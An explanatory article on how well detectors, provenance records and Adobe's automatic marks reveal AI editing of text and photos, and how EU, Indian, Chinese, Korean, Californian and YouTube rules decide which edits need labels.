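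Bao's team also checked MixDetect against EditLens. When several texts came from the same source, the two detectors agreed about which text AI had edited more in at least 97.9% of comparisons. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team trained MixDetect on the EditLens data, and detectors trained on the same examples can make the same mistakes.

A harder test used APT-Eval, a 2025 collection by Saha and Feizi of texts that models had polished to different requested degrees. MixDetect's average magnitude rose from 0.085 for the lightest polish to 0.317 for the heaviest. But the correlation between the requested degree and the score was only 0.578 for MixDetect and 0.470 for EditLens, so many individual texts were scored out of order. This is partly because a model may rewrite far more than requested, as Claude Haiku did with the student essay on self-driving cars.

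### Editing isn't a weak dose of generation

Shan, Lee and Hao (August 2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested whether AI editing leaves a fainter version of the traces found in a chatbot's own writing, which would let an editor read a low score on an ordinary detector as a sign of light editing. They took 1,000 texts by people, from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit and research abstracts, and had three models edit each one under 31 different prompts, from fixing grammar to adding detail, with three target amounts of change. After setting some texts aside, they compared 273,420 edited versions with the originals and with about 40,000 texts that eight models had generated from scratch.

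Researchers measured 14 simple features of style, two of which distinguished generated text from human writing. Generated text used words more evenly (higher entropy) and had a more varied vocabulary (higher lexical diversity). Using all 14 features, a basic classifier correctly told generated texts from human ones more than 90% of the time for seven of the eight models, compared with 50% for guessing.

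Edited text differed from generated text. Its vocabulary was only slightly more varied, and its entropy went down. The strongest sign of editing was lexical density, the share of words that carry content (unlike "the" or "of"), which had contributed little to spotting generated text. A low score from a detector built for chatbots' essays therefore doesn't show that a text was only lightly edited.

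The style features separated edited texts from generated ones much better than from human ones, but the magazine's editor mostly needs to tell edited texts from human ones. Neural detectors did substantially better at this, and combining the two methods improved the results further. This is consistent with the good scores of MixDetect, which is also a neural network. But one of its two versions learnt from generated texts in which every word had the maximum score, as if generation were the most extreme form of editing. Shan and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption.

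The three editing models date from 2024 and 2025, and authors now use newer ones. The classifier's one weak result was on GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model and one of the largest in the study, whose text it recognised only 79% of the time. If newer models write more like that one, simple style features will be less useful.

### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector produces many false accusations when few people break the rule. Suppose the magazine receives 1,000 articles, and its detector catches 90% of those that AI rewrote but wrongly flags 5% of the others, or 1% in a better version.

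| Articles that AI rewrote | Correct flags | Wrong flags at 5% | Share of flags that are wrong | Share wrong at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% | 35% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% | 9% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% | 1% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, and only the share of contributors who cheat differs. An editor needs to know that share to tell how likely a flag is to be correct, but she bought the detector because she doesn't know it.

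Wrong flags are also unlikely to fall evenly on honest contributors. In the middle row, suppose 600 of the 900 honest contributors used AI for spelling, as the magazine allows. If the detector flags 10% of those 600 and 2% of the 300 who used no AI, it wrongly flags 60 people in the first group and six in the second. Then 42% of all flags are wrong, and 60 of the 66 people wrongly flagged used only the help the magazine permits. Second-language writers would probably be overrepresented among them, because they have the most reason to use that help.

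Two detectors' errors probably aren't independent, because a naturally smooth writer will score as suspicious on both. If the errors were independent, requiring both detectors to agree would solve much of the false-positive problem, since two detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of human texts would both flag only 0.25% of them.

If an article is flagged as AI-written, it's still fair to ask the author for her draft, but the flag is a poor reason to reject the article. Wikipedia seems right not to allow sanctions based on style alone.

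### A perfect detector would still miss the point

With a detector that never made a mistake, the editor would know how much AI did, but not whether it had made anything false. One can score edits to the 60-word witness statement about the road accident by the rules that Bao and colleagues used to label their training texts. The intensities in the first two rows are assumptions.

| Edit | Scope Q | Intensity M | Magnitude S | Misleads an investigator? |
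|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two spellings corrected | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.003 | No |
| Half the words replaced by close synonyms | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Probably not |
| "I think he fell" becomes "he fell" | 0 | None | 0 | Yes |
| "The road was wet and the traffic was heavy" added | 0.13 | 1 | 0.13 | Yes |

Deleted words get no score, because they have no position in the finished text. Cutting "I think" therefore counts for less than correcting "ambulence", even though the cut turned the witness's guess into an observation. Any detector that sees only the finished text would have this problem, not just the one from Bao's team, because it can't mark a missing word, and "he fell" is an ordinary thing for a witness to write.

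Replacing "suggest" with "show" in the chemist's paper would probably also score low, because the two words mean similar things in context, even though that change matters most to her readers. A sentence that a program moves without changing will count largely as new, because the alignment has to keep words in order. This applies to both the harmless sentence about the bus stop and the one about the car.

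### Pictures without the camera file

Image detectors have similar problems. Some give one verdict for the whole image, based on traces that image models leave across the frame. If a photographer uses AI to remove a bystander who fills 2% of the picture, the other 98% still comes from the camera, so a single verdict either misses the edit or labels the whole picture as AI-made. Other detectors mark the areas whose fine grain or compression doesn't match their surroundings. That is more useful, but denoising smooths the grain everywhere and social networks recompress uploaded pictures, which weakens the traces.

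Visible mistakes are also getting rarer. Adobe advertises that Photoshop's Remove tool now clears an object's shadow and reflection along with the object, so alert readers will find fewer leftover shadows.

A map of suspicious areas can't show what used to be in them. Removing a speck of dust leaves much the same kind of patch as removing a small face. Neil Krawetz, working from the published file, mistook Paul Hansen's layered picture from Gaza for a composite, and it took the RAW file to show that he was wrong. An editor who can get the camera file should ask for it before paying for a detector.

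### What a signed record proves

Records made during editing reduce the need to guess afterwards. Content Credentials are one such record, and they follow an open technical standard called C2PA. When a program that supports the standard saves a picture, it lists the information it has about the file, such as the app used and the edits made. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the picture, and signs the list and the code with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the picture has changed since.

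Later programs can add their own entries. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* explains that when someone joins several pictures into one, the new file gets its own record, which keeps the history of each source. For a composite, this record is better than anything an analyst could work out from the pixels.

A camera's signature doesn't guarantee that a picture is truthful. If a photographer on a quay asks a fisherman to haul in an empty net, her camera can still sign an accurate record of the staged scene. If a phone adds invented craters to a photo of the moon before saving the file, its signature would cover those too. A valid record can also accompany a false caption. Ami Vitale's pictures from Guinea-Bissau were used to illustrate a kidnapping in Nigeria. Any signed records attached to them would have remained valid, though an editor who checked might have noticed the location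 if the camera had stored it.

Records also get lost. A screenshot makes a new picture with no history. Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins*, used Photoshop 2027's Generative Fill on a picture and exported the result in several formats. The JPEG, PNG and WebP files all carried the AI record, but the BMP file didn't, because that format has no place to store it. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that nobody used AI, especially for older pictures, because Adobe began attaching its automatic marks in August 2026 and hasn't added them to earlier files.

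### What triggers Adobe's automatic marks

Photoshop makes two separate kinds of record. Content Credentials are optional and keep a history of edits once the user turns them on. Users can't turn off the automatic mark. In Lightroom, another Adobe photo editor, a user found the mark on pictures he had edited with Generative Remove even though his Content Credentials were off. A moderator on Adobe's forum replied that this was by design.

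Adobe attaches the mark when someone uses "qualifying" generative tools to create or modify content, and says it does this because of new laws in California and the European Union. The mark may include the app, the model, the date and time, an identifier, and whether AI generated the whole work or only modified it. Adobe's list doesn't include which part of the picture changed or what was there before.

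So the mark fits the rules of photojournalism badly. Here is how some familiar edits would fare:

| What the photographer does | Automatic mark? | Allowed in a news picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Removes sensor dust with the Remove tool, generative AI on | Yes | Dust removal is, but not generative fill |
| Erases a bystander with Generative Fill | Yes | No |
| Erases a bystander with the Clone Stamp | No | No |
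| Darkens a crowd until it disappears | No | No |
| Stages the scene | No | No |

The mark gives the correct result on the origin test, because a model did supply new pixels in the first two rows. But an editor who relied on the mark alone would question the photographer in the dust example and publish the three pictures at the bottom.

CAPA, the Canadian photographers' association, bases its *AI Tool Guidelines* on such marks. It treats the Clone Stamp and the Spot Healing Brush as safe because they add no Content Credentials. Replacing the sky is also safe if the photographer took the picture of the new sky. CAPA's safe list for Luminar Neo, an editing program, includes tools that add fog, adjust eyes, noses and mouths, and reshape the torso. Any of these edits could get a news photographer fired.

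CAPA is concerned with whose work a picture is, not with regulating news, so a club competition can reasonably accept a borrowed sky if the photographer added it. But the list is inconsistent even as a guide to software. It treats Photoshop's Find Distractions as safe when set to "Automatic" and flags it when set to "Auto".

### The Times and Photoshop 2027

In November 2026 The New York Times decided it couldn't rely on its freelance photographers to know which tools were which. Meaghan Looram, its director of photography, and Josh Haner, one of the photo department's deputies, emailed contributors and told them not to use Photoshop 2027 (version 28.0.0 and every later update) on Times assignments for now. According to Brinsa, The Verge, a technology news site, and PetaPixel both reported this on 24 November, and a Times spokesperson, Graham James, confirmed it to both.

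Looram and Haner warned that photographers might not notice when the program's new features were using AI, and that pictures could end up with metadata "identifying photographs as AI-generated", as quoted in Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026). The email named no feature, and nobody has pointed to a Times photograph that the software altered or mislabelled. Adobe hadn't answered The Verge's questions when The Verge published its report.

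One worry is that a photographer will let a model change a news picture without realising it. In that case the mark is accurate, and the newspaper should welcome it. The other worry is that the mark will make an honest picture look invented. The Verge stressed this second worry, writing that even older options such as automated selection may now count as part of Adobe's AI suite. It called the metadata a blunt way of describing what happened to a photograph.

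Adobe says only generative tools leave a mark, which makes the first worry more convincing than the second. If Adobe is right, a photo won't be marked just because the photographer selected a face and brightened it, though it might be if The Verge is right. Adobe could settle the matter by publishing a list of the tools that leave a mark.

A photographer could use generative AI in Photoshop's Remove tool without knowing it. The tool has a mode with generative AI, a mode without it, and an Auto mode in which Photoshop chooses for each area. Someone who leaves it on Auto and clears a few specks of dust may not learn which method Photoshop used until she exports the file, when, according to Brinsa, it shows a warning. Secchi, a photographer, argues in *The New York Times tells photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027* (2026) that a picture editor ought to be able to ask him what he changed and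 get a straight answer, which is hard if the software made a decision he didn't know about.

Brinsa thinks the Times was right to base its ban on a version number instead of a list of functions, because a photographer on deadline can check the version in five seconds without understanding how any AI model works. Reuters' old list of tools had the same advantage.

But the version number is a poor proxy for the Times' concern. The Remove tool has had its Auto mode since October 2024, so photographers who stay on Photoshop 2026 still have it. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) points out that they may still get marks too, because Adobe began adding them before the new version came out. The older version also doesn't stop anyone from deliberately using generative tools. The instruction also has a practical problem, because Adobe's installer removes the old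 version by default when it installs the new one.

According to Adobe (2026), version 28.0 introduced Quick Compare, which shows the edited picture beside the original. A photographer could use it to check that she hasn't gone too far with her edits.

The Times isn't hostile to such records in general. Its parent company joined Adobe and Twitter in founding the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes them. In 2021 its research team built a prototype that recorded a news photograph's history from the camera through Photoshop to publication. A history like that would show an editor that the photographer had removed dust, while the automatic mark would show only that AI had modified the picture.

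Palmer (2025), a photojournalist who teaches at the University of Richmond, had already suggested a cleaner solution. He asked Adobe for a "Photoshop Neutral", an editing program with no generative AI, so that photographers could follow a ban on generative tools without knowing how each button works. They could still clone out a bystander, so editors would need the camera file as much as before, but the marks would stop causing trouble.

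### When the platforms read the marks

Adobe puts no visible label on pictures and lets each platform decide what users see. In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, labelled pictures "Made with AI" if their files contained industry markers for AI. This put the label on photographs that people had only retouched. Photographers complained, Brinsa writes, and in July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". In September it moved the label into a menu for pictures that its systems classified as only edited with AI, but kept it visible on those classified as wholly generated.

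The new wording was vaguer without being much more accurate. The September change was better because it distinguished modifying a picture from generating one, as Adobe's mark also does. But it still treats removing dust the same as removing a bystander, and a misleading edit gets the less prominent label.

Platforms aren't consistent either. LinkedIn says it shows an icon on any picture with Content Credentials. When Brinsa posted a Photoshop export that had the AI record, the icon appeared in the draft but disappeared when he published the post. A picture from Firefly, Adobe's image generator, kept its icon.

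In a more worrying case that Brinsa describes, a professional photographer complained in November 2026 that Instagram was labelling his clients' photos as AI-generated although they had come straight from camera files, and that Photoshop 2026 had reported AI-generated material in them on export. He may have overlooked something in his files. If he hadn't, the record was wrong from the start, and a signature would only have guaranteed that it hadn't been changed since.

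### Could a draft history be a camera file for writing?

Many word processors keep earlier versions of a document, with the time of each change. The magazine's editor could ask for this history, much as World Press Photo asks its late-round entrants for camera files. She could compare the author's first version with the last and find the missing "I think", which no detector can identify. She could also see whether a paragraph was written over an hour or added all at once.

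Neither pasted text nor gradual typing would prove much about who wrote a document. Authors sometimes paste in paragraphs they wrote on a phone or in an email to themselves. Anybody can retype a chatbot's answer by hand, or have an AI agent type it with plausible pauses and revisions.

The comparison with photography is weakest for drafts. Six neighbouring frames are hard to fake because the light and the passers-by have to match, and the photographer controlled neither. Drafts have no such outside constraint. A model can produce a clumsy first version, with spelling mistakes that it later corrects, as easily as a polished final one.

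A draft history can help an honest writer a lot, though it does little to catch a determined cheat. When Crikey removed Jo Tarnawsky's articles, she and Toby Walsh disagreed about how much AI had done. Versions from before she opened ChatGPT might not have persuaded him, but Crikey could have compared them with the published articles, and the argument would have been about particular sentences.

Even a genuine draft history can't replace the interview recording, because a quotation that was false from the start will be in every version. Drafts are also riskier to hand over than photographs, since a reporter's early versions may contain the name of a confidential source or an accusation that she dropped because she couldn't support it. World Press Photo examines files in confidence and only late in its contest. A magazine could be more restrained and ask for drafts only when somebody has raised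 a specific doubt, and only for the passage in question.

Software companies could make this easier. Adobe says its automatic marks can cover text and documents, but words lose the file's metadata when someone copies them into an email. Even if the mark survived, the chemist's journal would learn almost nothing from a note that AI had modified her paper. The editing program would be more useful if it saved her wording next to each change it made and digitally signed the pair, so that nobody could alter either one without detection. She could keep the log private and show it to the journal if a reviewer asked. The log wouldn't include anything she did with a chatbot in another window, so it couldn't prove that she had used little AI. But it would show whether she or the program had changed "suggest" to "show", and she could use it to find the change before submitting the paper.

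## Where have laws and platforms drawn the line?

Contests can exclude photographers and newspapers can fire them. Governments can also regulate software companies and members of the public who post pictures, and several now have laws on AI-generated content. Each had to decide which edits to exempt, because a law covering every use of AI would apply to spell-checkers.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets separate rules for providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, as Adobe does with Photoshop's generative tools. Deployers use such a system professionally, as a newspaper does when it retouches a picture. Providers must add a software-readable mark to the images, audio, video and text their systems produce. Deployers must tell the audience, visibly or audibly, when they publish a deepfake, and must label some AI-written text.

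Under the EU's AI Act, providers don't have to mark the output if the system only assists with standard editing, or if it doesn't substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. To interpret those phrases, regulators will probably use the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026. The Guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

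### What counts as standard editing?

The Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content. An edit goes further if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The Guidelines give examples on both sides:

| | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Grammar and spelling, minor polishing, translation | Summaries, rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
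| Light and colour | Minor colour correction, lightening, darkening, colourising a black-and-white picture | Extreme changes that alter the message |
| Objects and people | Removing dust, deleting or obscuring a background, blurring faces | Removing, replacing or inserting objects or people in a way that changes the meaning |
| Faces and bodies | Removing red eye, other cosmetic edits without substance | Replacing or substantially modifying a face, altering body shape or skin colour |
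| Frame and format | Minor cropping, format conversion, filling in pixels to fit a new shape | Composites that change how people or events appear |

Newspapers accepted much of what is in the middle column when it was done in the darkroom. The Commission is less strict about red-eye removal than the Associated Press, which forbids it.

Some of the exemptions would alarm a picture editor. Widening a street scene in Photoshop counts as filling in pixels to fit a new shape, even if the new pixels show buildings. But in a picture of an earthquake, the rule on inserting objects should cover those buildings, so the two examples conflict. The same conflict arises when someone deletes a background. Two hundred protesters standing behind a politician are the background, but removing them changes the picture's meaning.

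The Commission doesn't mention beauty filters by name. A filter that hides a spot is presumably a cosmetic edit, while one that slims a waist or lightens skin needs a mark. The edit that removed Rhiannon Morgan's skin condition from her workplace photograph falls between these. Whoever made it could call it cosmetic, but she could reasonably answer that it substantially changed how she looks.

Translation is exempt even though it replaces every word, because it is supposed to preserve the meaning. Summaries are sensibly treated differently, since someone or something has to choose what to leave out. But a program can also change the meaning while translating, for example by dropping a "may". The translation would then fall outside the exemption, and probably nobody would know.

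The Commission's position on rewriting is less clear. Its definition treats a material change to meaning, style or intent as going too far, but the rewriting in its example changes "style, structure and meaning". If a program makes a paragraph warmer without changing its claims, the paragraph seems to need a mark under the definition but not under the example.

### What changed from the May draft?

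The draft that the European Commission put out for consultation in May was stricter. It required a mark on translations, blurred faces, colourised pictures and pictures with any added object. It also required one when "backgrounds, objects or other information" were deleted from the original or obscured. This is close to the content test, which an analyst can apply by comparing two files.

The requirement in the final version depends mostly on whether the change affects the meaning, which is closer to the effect test. This is better for a newspaper that blurs a child's face. Readers can see the blur, and the draft would have required the same kind of mark on that picture as on one with an invented crowd.

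The Commission exempts conversion between colour and black and white in both directions, but this is harder to justify for colourising. When a program colours a photograph of a street in 1910, the green of a woman's dress is a guess, and viewers can't tell if it's wrong. Removing colour, which World Press Photo allows, doesn't have this problem.

The draft also listed turning a grey sky blue or a blue sky orange as examples of extreme colour changes. The final Guidelines still require a mark for extreme changes that alter the message, but they omit the sky examples. Under the final version, the Charlotte Observer photographer whose picture had the orange sky would have more room to argue that the edit didn't need a mark.

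### The provider can't see why the picture matters

A test based on meaning suits an editor better than a software company. Photoshop can remove litter from a wedding picture the same way it removes a politician's lawyer from a news picture, and Adobe has to decide whether to mark the file without knowing which the user has done.

Adobe seems to have chosen to mark anything made or edited with a generative tool. This is the safe choice, since over-marking does Adobe little harm, while an unmarked fake could lead to a fine. The Commission doesn't require it, because minor changes are exempt even when the same system can make major ones.

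Writing programs may err the other way and label too little. A company can reasonably describe its product as a grammar checker and leave the output unmarked, even if the program sometimes changes "I think he fell" to "he fell". The company doesn't know which sentences changed meaning, and would presumably fix them if it did.

The marking duty doesn't cover very short outputs, including image captions. That's understandable, because it's hard to hide a mark in six words. But a false caption can mislead people more than any retouching, as happened with the Guinea-Bissau photographs.

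### Deepfakes and passers-by

Under the AI Act, a deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission takes "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. A realistic street that nobody ever built can therefore count, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't.

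This is a demanding version of the effect test. It applies whether or not the deployer meant to deceive anyone, and it requires deployers to consider the people who will foreseeably see the picture, including children and older people who may be easier to mislead, not just an average viewer.

The Commission also allows for insignificant edits, such as removing a passer-by. This may not help the courthouse photographer, because the Commission says that substantial AI editing of the background in journalistic images may mislead people if it goes beyond "standard technical, editorial practices". The May draft was firmer and described such editing as likely to harm a picture's authenticity.

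By referring to editorial practice, the law effectively adopts photojournalists' rules. AP and World Press Photo forbid removing people from photos, so a newspaper that does this can hardly call it standard practice. An advertiser can, because fashion and advertising never had such a rule. The legal standard will also loosen if newsrooms relax their rules.

The labelling duty doesn't apply to people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way, even if they share the deepfake on social media. If private individuals in the EU used AI to invent a masked officer's face today, as people did after the Minneapolis shooting, they wouldn't have to label the result, although the company behind the tool would have to mark it.

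A retoucher who erases a bystander by hand with the Clone Stamp has no duty under Article 50 either, because no AI was involved. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent marking of deceptive pictures, whatever tool made them, among the steps that very large platforms may take to reduce risks.

The Commission considers a foreign deployer responsible if it foresees that people in the EU will see its work, for example because it posts a deepfake on the open internet. The altered picture of Xi Jinping's arrival that Donald Trump posted in September 2026 might fall under this rule, if whoever edited it used AI and the post wasn't purely personal. Even so, a European regulator seems very unlikely to fine him for it.

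Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional need only a discreet disclosure that doesn't spoil them. The audience must be able to recognise what kind of work it is, and when a deepfake both informs and entertains, the Commission gives priority to the informative side. The White House defended its picture of a crying Nekima Levy Armstrong as a meme, and that defence would be weak under this rule too.

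### Text that somebody has reviewed

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the courts. The rule covers an unreviewed AI summary of a town council's decision but not an AI-written fantasy novel.

The label is unnecessary if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has controlled it, and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. Publishers already use this responsibility test, but the Commission has made it stricter. Reviewers must know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar or glancing at the text before approving it isn't enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.

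The rule would have applied to the Chicago Sun-Times' list of nonexistent books, which nobody on the editorial team had reviewed, assuming that a summer reading list counts as a matter of public interest. It would probably not have applied to The Sacramento Bee's article on Eric Swalwell, because reporters did review that one, so readers would have seen an inaccurate article without a label.

Regulators may also struggle to find out whether a review happened. Under the Code of Practice that accompanies the law, publishers don't have to document the review of individual texts, and established media can rely on their existing procedures. Keeping regulators out of newsroom files makes sense, since the files may identify confidential sources. But without records of each review, outsiders can't easily tell a publisher who skims an article from one who checks every quotation.

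The two halves of Article 50 also treat translation differently. The provider of a translation program doesn't have to mark its output. For publishers, the Commission lists an AI translation of a human-written article as an example of text that needs no label because someone has reviewed it. This implies that a newspaper would need to label an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest. That seems right, since the newspaper can ask a bilingual colleague to check the translation, which the software company can't do.

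### The Code of Practice and the deadlines

Independent experts drafted the Code, which the European Commission (2026) published in June. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the law. About 190 had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission.

Providers that sign must normally use at least two kinds of marking, because no available technique is good enough alone. These are digitally signed metadata attached to the file and an invisible watermark in the content, which should survive if somebody strips the metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and passages under 200 tokens (words or parts of words) need no watermark. The 60-word witness statement about the road accident is therefore too short to need a mark, whatever the program did to it.

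When AI alters content, the Code encourages providers to record the kind of operation, such as removing an object. An editor would learn much more from this than from a note that AI modified the file, but unfortunately the record is optional.

Deployers who sign the Code can use a free EU icon that combines "AI" with "generated" or "modified". The Code also encourages them to disclose what the AI changed, such as a face. Its drafters acknowledge that a label is meant to tell people about the content's artificial origin, not whether the content is trustworthy. An accurate reconstruction of a prison cell and a fabricated one would therefore get the same icon.

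Most of Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, including the deployers' duty to label deepfakes and unreviewed text. The EU postponed only the duty to mark AI output, and only for generative systems already on the market by that date. Their providers had until 2 December to comply, while newer systems had to comply at once (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the extension has ended. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

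The duties don't apply to pictures made before 2 August. For text, the publication date matters, so an article that a model wrote in July needs a label if somebody publishes it unreviewed in September.

### India, China, South Korea and California

In February 2026, India amended its rules for internet companies to cover computer-generated or computer-altered audio and visual material that shows a person or event in a way people are likely to take for genuine. Companies whose tools produce such material must label it and embed data about its origin, and large social media platforms must ask users to declare it. These requirements do not apply to text.

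India exempts "routine or good-faith" editing, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, provided the edit does not materially alter, distort or misrepresent the substance, context or meaning of the original. Good intentions are not enough, so a photographer who honestly thinks a bystander is irrelevant still loses the exemption if removing him materially changes what the picture shows.

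Under China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, services that generate or edit content with AI must put a hidden label in its metadata. Where the result might confuse the public, they must also add a label that people can see or hear. These services include chatbots, writing programs, voice imitation and face swapping. People who post such content must declare it, and platforms must check for the hidden labels.

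The Chinese measures have no general exemption for standard editing, and the 2022 rules they build on cover image enhancement and restoration. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the provider must first explain that the user will be responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, regulates companies that offer AI products and services, so ordinary users have no duty to label. The companies must indicate when generative AI has produced something, and must clearly tell people when sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from real ones were made with AI. The rule is lighter for artistic works. The Act does not list harmless edits. The government promised at least a year without fines while companies adjust.

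California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It requires providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to include a hidden disclosure naming the company and the system in images, video and audio. The law does not cover text. Providers must also give users the option of a visible disclosure and offer a free tool that detects the disclosures.

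The law has no exemption for standard editing, and its wording leaves some doubt about whether edits are covered. The optional visible label is for content that the system "created or altered". The hidden label is for content the system "created", although the label must include the time of any alteration. A company could argue that removing a speck of dust doesn't create content. Adobe, which has to comply with both this law and the European one, still marks files edited this way.

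### What YouTube leaves out

Since 2024, YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic material they have meaningfully altered or generated. Its examples include making a real person appear to do something they didn't do, and altering footage of a real event or place. Creators don't have to disclose colour adjustments, background blur, beauty filters, or AI help with a script.

YouTube creators also don't have to disclose sharpening and upscaling. World Press Photo, by contrast, excludes every picture enlarged with AI, and an American judge excluded Joshua Puloka's enhanced phone video from a murder trial. Puloka could have uploaded that video to YouTube without a disclosure, as long as YouTube regarded the enhancement as only upscaling.

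A looser rule is reasonable for holiday videos, but YouTube also hosts a lot of footage that people treat as evidence. The exemption depends on what the operation is called, and "upscaling" can mean anything from smoothing an edge to inventing the object in someone's hand.

### Four edits under seven rules

Suppose a news website uses AI to correct a photograph's colour slightly, and generative AI to remove a bystander from it and enlarge it. It also has a chatbot rewrite a paragraph of the accompanying article. For YouTube, the same edits are to a video and its script. The answers are interpretations of the rules, since most of these cases haven't come before a regulator or court.

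| Rule | Colour correction | Bystander removed | AI enlargement | Paragraph rewritten | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, provider's hidden mark | No | Yes, if the meaning changes | Probably not, unless it changes a face or the meaning | Yes, beyond minor polishing | Effect |
| EU, deployer's visible label | No | Probably, in a news picture | Probably not, unless it misleads | Only if nobody reviewed it | Effect for pictures, responsibility for text |
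| India | No | Yes, if it materially changes the meaning | Probably not, unless it distorts | Text is outside the rules | Effect |
| China | Unclear | Hidden label, and a visible one if it could confuse people | Hidden label, and a visible one if it could confuse people | Yes | Origin, then effect |
| South Korea | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Probably | Origin, then effect |
| California, hidden disclosure | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Text is outside the law | Origin |
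| YouTube | No | Yes, if it meaningfully alters a real event | No | No | Effect |

All of them also use the disclosure test, since they require a mark or label. None of them forbids the edit, so the news website could lawfully remove the bystander under any of them if it labelled the picture. World Press Photo would exclude the picture even with a label.

The rules agree most on colour correction and least on enlargement, because enlarging a picture with a model adds new detail even when the picture as a whole gives the right impression. The rules in China, South Korea and probably California focus on where the pixels came from, so they lean towards requiring enlarged pictures to be marked. Those of the EU, India and YouTube focus more on what viewers will believe, and are mostly based on the assumption that an enlarged picture will look like the original. That assumption is reasonable for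 a well-lit landscape, but not for a face only a few pixels wide.

The origin test is also simpler for companies to apply. Adobe knows when its generative model has supplied pixels, but it can't know what readers will think. But the test also leads companies to mark many harmless pictures.

### Does "substantially" solve anything?

"Substantially" and "materially" are arguably no clearer than the "minor" and "excessive" of Campbell's photo editors. Before the final Guidelines came out, Garina (2026) noted in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the line between deepfakes and ordinary editing was still drawn case by case. The final version hasn't changed that. At one point the Commission explains that an alteration is substantial if the AI has manipulated the material "significantly", which is only a synonym.

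Courts handle words like this all the time. Drivers have to take reasonable care, and judges in copyright cases decide whether somebody copied a substantial part of a book. Nobody can define either phrase precisely, but the laws work because each decision gives people another case to compare theirs with. A precise list would be easy to get around, and new software would make it outdated, as happened with Reuters' list.

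This is a good reply for deployers. If a newspaper publishes a picture with a bystander edited out, a court can look at the camera file, hear from the editor and consider what readers would have believed. It can also consider that the picture ran with a news story and not an advertisement. The word "substantially" lets the judge use all of this, while a rule that counted altered pixels wouldn't.

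It works much less well for the provider. The moment somebody saves a file, Photoshop has to decide whether to mark it, with no camera file from the scene, no caption and no judge. A later ruling on the courthouse picture wouldn't help much, because the software can't tell a courthouse bystander from a stranger on a beach. Courts also need somebody to bring a case, and viewers rarely complain about a removal they can't see. Article 50 has been in force for four months, so there is hardly any case law yet.

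The law could reduce the difficulty by requiring from providers only what they can know. A program can record that it removed an object from the lower left of a picture without determining whether the object mattered. Because the newspaper knows why it is publishing the picture, it could then decide whether the removal was substantial and take responsibility for that decision. The Code's optional record of each operation already covers the provider's half of this arrangement, except that it doesn't require the location of the change within the picture.

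## What do audiences find misleading, and do labels help them?

Most of the laws and platform rules on AI content rely on labels, which only work if people understand them. The effect test also depends on the audience. Researchers have asked readers directly, and some of the answers pose problems for both tests.

### Which uses do people accept?

In June and July 2025 the polling firm YouGov surveyed about 12,000 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US for *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), published by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. YouGov asked how comfortable they were with journalists using AI for particular tasks.

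| Task | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Correcting an article's spelling and grammar | 55% |
| Translating it | 53% |
| Writing a headline | 41% |
| Rewriting the article for different readers | 30% |
| Making a realistic image when there is no photograph | 26% |
| Creating an artificial presenter or author | 19% |

People accept AI more readily for tasks that should leave the meaning unchanged than for tasks in which a model supplies the content. They have good reason to be wary of using AI to rewrite text for different readers, since The Sacramento Bee mixed up the accounts of Eric Swalwell's accusers that way.

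But discomfort doesn't show that people feel deceived. Using AI to correct spelling misleads nobody, yet only 55% were comfortable with it. Some of the rest may have had no opinion, and others probably objected for reasons other than deception. Far more people expected AI to make news cheaper to produce than more expensive, and more expected it to make news less trustworthy than more trustworthy.

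Only 33% thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. The figure was 57% among people who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who strongly distrust it. This is a problem for the responsibility test, because the EU lets publishers leave the label off text that somebody has reviewed, but most of the public doesn't assume that the review happens. Trust in news has since fallen to 37% across 48 markets, according to *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*, the University of Oxford's summary of the institute's 2026 survey of almost 100,000 people.

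The most detailed work on pictures comes from T. J. Thomson of RMIT University in Australia and his colleagues. MediaPost's *The AI Comfort Zone* reports that the audiences they studied were most comfortable with tasks such as resizing images, and least comfortable with virtual presenters and with using generative AI to widen pictures involving people. This contrast resembles the one between adding trees to an advertisement and adding people to a news picture.

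The journalists in the team's report, *Generative AI & journalism*, felt similarly. They preferred to use AI for illustrations, mostly ones that don't look like photographs, rather than in place of a camera.

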